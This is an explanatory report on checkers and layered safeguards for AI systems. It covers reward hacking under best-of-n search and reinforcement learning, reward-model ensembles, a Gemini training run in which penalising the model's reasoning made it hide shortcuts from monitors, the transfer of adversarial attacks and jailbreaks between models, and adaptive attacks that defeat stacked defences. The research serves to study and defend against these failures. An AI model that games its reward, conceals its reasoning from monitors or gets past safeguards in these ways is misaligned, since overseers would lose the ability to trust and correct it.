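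The same problem arises when engineers prove that software meets its specification. On Ariane 5, the specification called for the shutdown that led to the rocket's loss, so a proof that the software followed it would not have helped. A proof may also be about a simplified model of the software instead of the code that customers run. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's cloud division proves security properties of a model, written in Lean, of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then tests the production code against that model. The tests can miss a difference between the model and the code if none of the test inputs reveals it.

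### Conditions for a useful checker

- **It accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones.** For a generator that is right 70% of the time, a checker that approves everything gives correct verdicts 70% of the time and has no verifier gain.
- **The answer is easier to check than to produce.** Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual recall.
- **The checker can still catch this generator's errors.** Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of one model's wrong answers and 17% of a stronger one's, so developers should measure false acceptance again whenever they upgrade the generator.
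- **The checker didn't produce the answer, or it has new evidence.** All six medical-image models favoured their own errors, but in *VeriHarness* the same model improved its work by consulting source files and looking for specific faults.
- **Someone has checked the specification.** Tests and proof checkers take it as given, which is why experts had to vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof.

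## What happens when a generator is optimised against its checker?

Developers use checkers to improve a generator as well as to filter its output. They may have the generator make many attempts and keep the one the checker scores highest (best-of-n sampling), or they may train the generator on the checker's verdicts. Both methods reward a wrong output that the checker accepts as much as a right one, so both select for the checker's mistakes. A verifier gain measured on ordinary outputs then no longer applies.

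### How repeated attempts find a rare flaw

Suppose a coding model faces 1,000 problems. On 800 of them, each attempt is right 70% of the time. The other 200 are too hard, and it never gets them right. The checker accepts every right program and rejects every wrong one, except for one rare kind of wrong program that it always accepts. The generator writes such a program in one attempt out of 1,000, on any problem. It keeps trying until the checker accepts something or its attempts run out. On average, this gives:

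| Attempts allowed per problem | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 799 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 799 | 20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 799 | 128 | 14% |

Within ten attempts, the generator solves nearly every problem it can solve. After that, almost every new program the checker accepts is wrong. With one attempt per problem, the generator fails on 440 problems and the checker misses one of those failures. With 1,000 attempts, the generator fails on 201 problems and the checker misses 128 of those failures, even though neither the generator nor the checker has changed.

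The result is worse if the checker assigns scores and gives the flawed program the highest one, because that program then outranks correct answers too. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the flawed program turns up at least once on 63% of all problems, including the easy ones.

Adding a second checker that also wrongly accepts one attempt in 1,000 would make the search about 1,000 times as long if the two checkers' errors were independent, but only about three times as long if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

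Training a generator against a checker can find a flaw in the checker faster than sampling, because each accepted output makes similar outputs more likely. Suppose one in a thousand attempts is a flawed program that the checker accepts. If every round of training doubled the odds of that program, it would make up about half of all attempts after ten rounds.

*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for writing programs that passed a test function. A program could replace that function with its own version. The prompt named the function but didn't mention this loophole. Before training, the model tried to exploit it in 0.09% of answers. In every run, it began exploiting the loophole regularly within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, 79% of its answers to evaluation problems passed only the tests it had written. Another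 14% were correct but replaced the tests anyway. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Ensembles of reward models

Many tasks have no test function, so developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people would prefer and use its scores to train the generator. In 2023, two groups studied whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one.

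Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They had it label pairs of answers, then used those labels to train five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers with the ensemble, rather than with a single small model, improved the final result by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when they reversed a quarter of the labels.

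With the reversed labels, picking answers by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimisation. Taking the lowest score prevented it, because one member that rates a bad answer correctly is enough to keep that answer's combined score low. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the members also worked. Under reinforcement learning, both of these rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

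Those results probably make ensembles look safer than they are. The large model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. If human raters favour long answers, for instance, all five reward models could learn to overrate length, and this experiment would not have shown it.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences for summaries and assistant replies, and on human-labelled data for factual consistency. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, again varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. At every size, reward models that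 did not share the selecting model's pretraining scored those outputs markedly lower than models that did.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Summaries became too long when the researchers trained for quality, and too short when they trained for factual accuracy. Combining the members' scores could not remove these errors because every member made them. All the members had learned from the same preference data, and changing the random seed does not correct a bias in that data.

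Separate pretraining is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper ensembles, including some that use one shared model with several final scoring layers. It cites a comparison in which ensembles with small trainable additions to the model resisted reward hacking better than those with several scoring layers. Sharing more of the model saves money but leaves fewer parts that can differ between members.

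### What later work adds

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that independent errors average out as an ensemble grows, but a generator trained against the ensemble still converges on whatever gets the highest average score, even when that score reflects a bias the members share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on school mathematics using the judgements of several models. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's score kept rising, much as had happened with a single judge.

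Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far a search can exploit a panel of judges. The highest-scoring of K answers may have earned its place partly through error. If the judges' average error has variance v and follows a bell curve, the expected overstatement of the selected answer's score is at most:

√(2v · ln K)

This leaves out any constant error that affects all answers to a question equally, since it can't change which one wins. For equally noisy judges, v is one judge's error variance divided by the effective number of votes. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives these limits, in standard deviations of one judge's error:

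| Answers to choose from | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The limit is higher with a million answers, even for an unlimited panel, than it is for five judges with 1,000 answers. Rare but very large errors, like the one in the coding example, don't follow a bell curve and can exceed these limits.

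Disagreement among the judges can't reveal the part of their error that they all share. If every judge adds the same undeserved bonus to certain answers, the scores are identical to what they would be if those answers were that much better. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence of quality from outside the scores.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five small reward models on school arithmetic, with 32 attempts per problem from a very weak generator. Averaging the five models' scores selected a right answer on 10% of problems, about three percentage points more than a single model did on average. At least one attempt was right on about 37% of problems, so averaging missed most of the possible gain. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was detectably better at selecting right answers than the plain average.

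### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning as a second check and notice that a model plans to cheat, even if the finished answer looks fine. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training damaged this check in one run at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's answers but was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

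Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone watching only the terms might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

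In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The experiment was small and did not produce a released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The penalised model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have been weakened but not useless.

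Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. A model with more control could leave out signs of a shortcut even if nobody had trained it to.

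### Keeping a checker out of training

A developer can reserve one checker for measurement and never train on its verdicts. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early example by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train an assistant and the other to measure the result. The two scores diverged as the assistant moved further from its starting point, a sign that it was exploiting the first reward model. But both reward models had the same pretraining, so the second probably shared some of the first one's flaws and understated the problem.

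A reserved checker should therefore differ from the training checker in more than its random seed. It also has to stay out of both training and model selection. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest on the reserved checker, this is best-of-20 selection against that checker, and the winning score will partly reflect the checker's errors.

Replacing the checker with a fresh one can expose flaws that the generator has learned to exploit. The evidence for this is indirect. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with different pretraining gave lower scores to outputs that another reward model had favoured, but they also scored formulaic answers too highly, as that model did. If the developer starts training the generator against the fresh checker, the generator can start learning to exploit that checker's flaws too.

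Repeated testing on held-out cases, where people or reliable tests determine the right answer, can catch shared errors that no comparison between checkers would reveal. It works best on outputs that have already passed the checker. In the coding example with 1,000 attempts, inspecting 20 accepted programs would have a 95% chance of turning up at least one wrong one. Having the same chance of finding the flaw among random attempts at the hard problems would take about 3,000 inspections. Testing also has to continue throughout training, because a result from before the model discovers a loophole is weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

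Guaranteeing a limit on how much a search can exploit a panel takes far more data than detecting the exploitation. Afrin and Shihab developed a statistical certificate that gives such a limit, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take around 100,000 pairs.

A developer who keeps a good checker out of training also gives up a way to remove bad behaviour. *Steering RL Training* shows how effective training with a checker can be. When the researchers penalised every answer that an exact monitor identified as cheating, the cheating rate was about 0% instead of 79%. When they only excluded those answers from training, it was 0.9%. In both cases, the model also became a slightly better programmer than one trained without the loophole.

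Few developers have an exact monitor, so the researchers simulated less accurate ones by flipping some of the exact monitor's verdicts. With a monitor that was 90% accurate, the penalty left an average cheating rate of 15%, and one run learned to cheat during training. Less accurate monitors also reduced the model's coding ability more, probably because they penalised honest programs. A real monitor may be riskier than these simulations suggest, because its mistakes are likely to follow a pattern that a model can learn. Some runs in the same study learned to exploit flaws in their monitors.

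But accuracy alone did not determine the result. A probe reading the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalising the answers it flagged reduced cheating to 0%. A developer who never trained on such a probe would give up that large benefit. The developer could instead train on the probe and keep a different kind of checker out of training, such as people inspecting the finished programs, to detect whether the model later learned to evade the probe.

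## Why can one attack fool several different models?

Training a generator against a checker can accidentally expose flaws that an attacker would look for deliberately. An adversarial input made to fool one model often fools another that the attacker has never had access to, which researchers call transfer. Transfer weakens redundancy because an attacker who defeats one part of a system may defeat the others with no extra work.

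### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial inputs using a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results, and gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative.

Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes handwritten 7s from 3s in pictures of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. For simplicity, let every weight be +1 or −1, and let a positive score mean 7. One picture of a 7 scores 15. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a weight of +1 by 0.05 and brightens every other pixel by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05, so the 784 changes lower it by 39.2, to −24.2, and the classifier now labels the picture a 3, though a person would still see a 7.

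Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by about 1.4 and have less than a one in a trillion trillion chance of changing the answer. In general, if n input numbers each change by ε and the weights have an average size of m, an attacker can move the score by εmn. The effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n, so the attacker's advantage increases with n.

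Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much. To attack a neural network, they calculated how each pixel affected the network's error and shifted every pixel in the direction that increased it. One network trained to recognise all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

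### From one model to the next

Suppose someone trains a second linear classifier on other pictures of the same digits. Its weights have the same sign as the first one's on 75% of the pixels, and it also gives the picture a score of 15. When the attack on the first classifier is applied to the second, the changes to 588 pixels lower the score and the changes to the other 196 raise it. Overall, the score drops by 19.6, so the second classifier also labels the picture a 3. An attack of this size transfers if the two classifiers' weights have the same sign on only about 69% of the pixels. If the attacker doubles the change to each pixel, 60% is enough.

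Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, they gave a linear classifier the digits they had altered to fool a neural network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, so a majority vote among such models could easily pick the wrong answer.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later undermined part of this explanation by finding that networks behave unusually non-linearly along the direction of an attack. The linear example still shows how tiny changes can add up and carry over to a similar model, but it doesn't fully describe what happens inside a deep network.

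### Shared boundaries and fragile patterns

A model's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how close different models' boundaries are to each other, using the square root of the summed squared pixel changes as the distance. For two neural networks that recognise digits, an attack had to move a picture by 1.64 on average to cross the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary was only about 0.32 away from the first, so an attack that slightly overshot one boundary would usually cross the other. The boundaries were also close in directions unrelated to any attack, such as from one digit towards another. Attacks therefore seem to transfer between models as a by-product of the models learning the same task well.

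They also counted how many perpendicular directions of attack worked on each picture. For a pair of simple networks, about 44 directions fooled the first, and 25 of these also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, 15 directions fooled the first, and 2 of these also fooled the second. Even so, random mixtures of the 15 directions fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time.

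Two accurate models can both be easy to fool without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial clue to pictures of 3s and 7s. The values of two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, but a slightly more complex model relied on it. Small changes fooled each model but had no effect on the other. An attacker could still fool both by making both sets of changes to the same picture.

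Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the transfer of attacks between models to the training data. They argued that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right label, and that tiny changes to an image can reverse these patterns. A model trained only for accuracy will use them as readily as it uses ears or tails. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns, even if their designs differ, so one attack can fool both.

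In their main experiment, they altered each image slightly until a standard model put it in a chosen wrong class, and then gave it that wrong label. An altered picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. They trained new models on these images and tested them on ordinary ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
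|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the best evidence for the theory. In that version, all the pictures in a class got the same wrong label, so a model that learned from what people can see would have misclassified ordinary images. The models must have learned something useful from patterns that people overlook.

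Ilyas and colleagues then compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original model. Five designs is a small sample, but Preetum Nakkiran found complementary evidence by constructing attacks that did not transfer. Models trained on the images from those attacks learned nothing useful. Fragile patterns in the data therefore seem to explain many of the attacks that transfer, but not every adversarial input.

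A newer explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and an attacker can change some features to disturb others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small artificial networks by controlling which input features tended to occur together. When the features were unrelated, networks that started from different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. These figures come from toy networks, and the researchers say that no single explanation accounts for all adversarial inputs, but the result suggests why transfer can vary so much between pairs of models.

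### Transfer between recent image models

Developers often harden image models with adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that hardened models share weaknesses of their own. Hardened models classified 48% of images correctly under attacks made against standard models, but only 13% under attacks made against other hardened models. Standard models classified 33% correctly under attacks made against other standard models. Anyone who pairs two hardened models should therefore test them with attacks made against a third hardened model.

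Attacks on a neural network can also affect very different kinds of classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on classifiers that receive only a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image. These classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy. However, in preliminary tests four of the five kinds had classified only 23% to 41% of ordinary images correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how well a good backup of this type would resist these attacks.

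Systems that combine vision and language have given more mixed results. Two studies in 2024 failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such systems. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure using two hypothetical networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. The same change to their internal states affects them differently, because the same numbers mean different things in each network. If the internal state has 4,096 numbers and one network's internal state is a randomly rotated version of the other's, a change that works on the first network typically has less than 2% of that effect on the second.

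Many vision-language systems add a vision encoder, which processes images, to an existing language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal state than like ordinary input. Text attacks on the same systems did transfer, though a single attack could succeed every time on one system and never on another. Attacks seemed to transfer better between systems built on the same language model.

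For images altered to cause wrong captions or answers, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that an attack's transfer to other models depended mainly on the vision encoder, and that sharing a language model made little difference. The vision encoder processes the altered image, so two products that use the same one may fail together even if their language models differ. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) found that attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction, so testers need to try both.

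### Transfer between recent language models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. Strong jailbreaks tended to transfer between the most similar models and sometimes transferred between dissimilar ones. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure of similarity and attacks made of automatically optimised text. It found a correlation between similarity and transfer of 0.91 within model families and −0.34 between families. High similarity is therefore a warning sign, but dissimilar models can still be vulnerable to the same attack.

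Success rates also depend heavily on the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied text optimised to hijack an AI agent through the material it reads. *JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreaks produced by another method, and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compared successive versions of Google's open Gemma models.

| Study | Attack made against | Tried on | Success rate |
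|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* | Qwen3-4B | Other Qwen models | 22–36% |
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 | 44% |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment* | One Gemma generation | The same generation | 12–34% |
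| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment* | One Gemma generation | Another generation | 1–8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the transferred attacks in one study and about four in five in another. The studies had different goals and scored success differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a designer who had seen only the first result would have been too optimistic. The Gemma results show that even models from one developer can have largely different weak points.

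Using models with different weak points doesn't always stop an attacker who has several methods. *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of attacks that use images, includes one method that worked on almost every model tested except Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to another method in the collection.

### Why attacks need different arithmetic

A low joint failure rate means the parts rarely all fail together by accident, but an attacker needs only one input that every part gets wrong. If one in 10,000 harmful outputs gets past both checkers, an attacker who tries harmful outputs at random will need about 10,000 attempts on average, but one who knows how the checkers work may need far fewer.

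The digit classifiers show how large the difference can be. Suppose several of them have completely unrelated weights, so that any two agree on only half the pixels. An attack on one then leaves the others' scores roughly where they were, and a test of transfer would make the group look well protected. But an attacker who knows all the weights can choose each pixel's change by majority, darkening it if most of the classifiers give it a positive weight and brightening it otherwise. With three classifiers, each one agrees with the majority on about 75% of the pixels. To fool all three, the attacker needs to change each pixel only twice as much as for one:

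| Unrelated classifiers | Chance that all fail by accident, if each independently fails on 1% of inputs | Change per pixel needed to fool all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion billion | about 0.07 |

Going from one classifier to nine makes an accidental joint failure 10 million billion times less likely, but the attacker's change only has to be about 3.7 times as large. That change is still far below 0.25, a size that leaves real digits readable. Unrelated weights do give some protection, since a change of 0.02 would fool all nine classifiers if they were identical. Real networks aren't linear, so these exact numbers don't apply to them, but experiments on real defences have found a similar pattern.

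### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. It distinguishes a static attacker, who doesn't know about the defences, from an adaptive attacker, who knows how they work and designs the attack to get past all of them. The study tested three combinations against adaptive attacks, using images of digits and small photographs.

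One combination, feature squeezing, ran a classifier on an original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and raised an alarm if the results differed too much. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary digits from those altered by a static attacker, who does not adapt to the defence. Warren He and colleagues defeated it on every digit they tried. Without a defence, their attack needed an average change of 1.38, on the same scale that Tramèr and colleagues used. Reducing the colours raised this to 3.86 and the full combination raised it to 4.76, so most of the protection came from reducing the colours.

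Another combination used a general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the digits. Its designers expected that no attack would fool all of them at once, so disagreement would reveal an attack. The adaptive attack made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. This took a change 81% larger than the one needed to fool a single classifier.

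The last combination used three attack detectors that different groups developed, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took an average change of 0.11, and fooling all three detectors as well took 0.18. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in each photograph, a change of 0.18 typically alters each number by less than the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

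He et al. also measured how often attacks on some of these detectors fooled the others. Attacks on either of two detectors got past the third more than 90% of the time, so the third added little. Attacks on the third got past the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. A tester who used only those attacks would have concluded that the other two detectors were a good safeguard, yet an adaptive attack defeated all three together.

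Redundancy therefore needs testing with adaptive attacks, which show what the whole combination can withstand. Transfer tests only show what an attacker can do with knowledge of one part. Assuming the attacker has full knowledge is reasonable even when a system's design is secret, because an attacker can often practise on similar public models. The problem also extends beyond image classifiers to language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and hijacked instructions.

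Testers should also try transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that some defences barely move a model's decision boundary but hide the information an attacker uses to find it. A direct attack on such a model may fail, while one made against an undefended model still succeeds against it. Even if every attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. Similarly, He and colleagues measured the smallest changes their method found, and a better method might have found smaller ones.

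## Do several layers of safeguards around a language model add up?

AI companies don't expect any single safeguard to stop every harmful request, so they put several around each model. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it is standard in fields such as nuclear safety. It works only if later layers catch what earlier ones miss.

### What each layer sees

| Layer | What it sees | What it can easily miss |
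|---|---|---|
| The model's own training to refuse | The conversation, as the model replies | Requests that the model mistakes for acceptable ones |
| Classifier on the request | The request, before the model answers | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Classifier on the answer | The answer alone | Answers that are harmful only in light of the request |
| Monitoring of use | Many conversations, usually afterwards | A single harmful answer, which the user already has |

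Each layer can catch some of what another misses. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a classifier on the request can block attempts to get around the classifier on the answer. Monitoring can find misuse that isn't visible in any single request. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a tool that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud.

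Some layers work before anyone sends a request. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers filtering training data and controlling who gets access to the model, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds sandboxes that contain models during research.

### Multiplying miss rates

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why defence in depth is attractive. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together one time in ten billion.

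Correlated misses weaken this protection. Suppose a model's refusal training misses 20% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%. If the misses were independent, 1% of harmful requests would get through both. At an error correlation of 0.3, 3.6% get through, because the classifier misses 18% of the requests that the model failed to refuse. Multiplying miss rates gives the correct total if testers measure each layer on the requests that got past the earlier layers. Developers often test layers separately, so they don't measure those rates.

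### Seven safeguards around two small models

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the overlap between seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to misuse. Two safeguards filter requests by their wording. One blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, and the other looks for unusual strings of characters. Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer. A separate guard model classifies requests and answers. The last two are an instruction that encourages refusal and a majority vote over slightly altered copies of the request.

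The test set had 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard. A second attack used a different method and made about one-thirtieth as many attempts.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Unusual-string filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
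| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | – | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | – | 83% |

Against the first attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards made no detectable difference to security but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. Those six weaker safeguards did stop more attacks together than the best of them did alone. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against all six and 65% against the best one. None of the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers tested did better than its stronger member.

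The second attack reversed the ranking. It succeeded about as often with the guard model in place as with no safeguard, while the refusal instruction, which had been useless against the first attack, cut its success rate by two thirds. A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has a reason to use both, although the refusal instruction causes many false alarms.

### Three ways to measure overlap

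Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three meanings of "failing together." Two safeguards may let through the same harmful requests when an attacker works on each one separately. They may both let through the same exact prompt. Or an attacker may defeat the whole stack, which is what matters to a company that deploys it.

When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs that didn't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model had a similar correlation, 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, much as some inputs were harder for all programs in the Eckhardt and Lee model. Accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The experiment couldn't show that any pair shared weaknesses beyond those of the model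 they were protecting.

Sending the same prompts to every safeguard also revealed that two of them, the improbable-text filter and the early probe, had no effect. Neither blocked any of 800 attack prompts, so their failures had a correlation of 1. Testers can detect such safeguards by including the unprotected model in the comparison.

A layer can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it.

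Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how often the attack would beat the complete stack by counting the harmful requests on which it had beaten every safeguard separately. For the six weaker safeguards, the prediction was 47% and the measured rate was 57%. For the four pairs, the predictions were seven to nine percentage points too low. The researchers attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards.

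Chance probably explains much of the gap for the pairs. A single run against the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests on which both runs succeed would therefore lower the measured success rate by about seven points, even with no safeguard in place.

The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for false alarms. In all three repetitions, the full stack refused 23 harmless requests that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. The refusal instruction and the altered copies both change what the model reads, so together they can trigger refusals that neither triggers alone.

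On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request. The two models date from 2023 and the safeguards are fairly crude, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. An automated grader judged which attacks had succeeded, and it disagreed with a human annotator often enough that differences of a few percentage points are unreliable.

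### What developers have published

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier on requests and another on answers, both trained on examples generated from written rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that people spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused many more harmless requests. The later version was similarly robust in automated tests, but these are weaker evidence than the human attacks.

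In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs by paying people to attack them, and counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first design | User traffic refused |
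|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The second design had fewer classifiers than the first, but attackers found high-risk attacks less than half as often. Some answers look harmless until a reader compares them with the request, and two classifiers that each see half of the exchange can both miss the connection. Giving one checker more information may therefore help more than adding another checker.

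The counts are too small to rank the designs firmly. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, for either of the last two designs. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

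In the third design, the stronger classifier checks only what the cheap one flags, so the system blocks an exchange only if both flag it, unlike a chain in which any checker can veto an output. Take the two independent checkers from the first example in this report, which each pass 10% of harmful outputs and stop 5% of good ones. Requiring both to flag an output would pass 19% of harmful outputs and stop 0.25% of good ones. This arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, but the second stage can't catch anything that the first one passes. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag anything slightly suspicious. Because a miss by either stage lets a harmful exchange through, it is better for both stages to miss the same ones.

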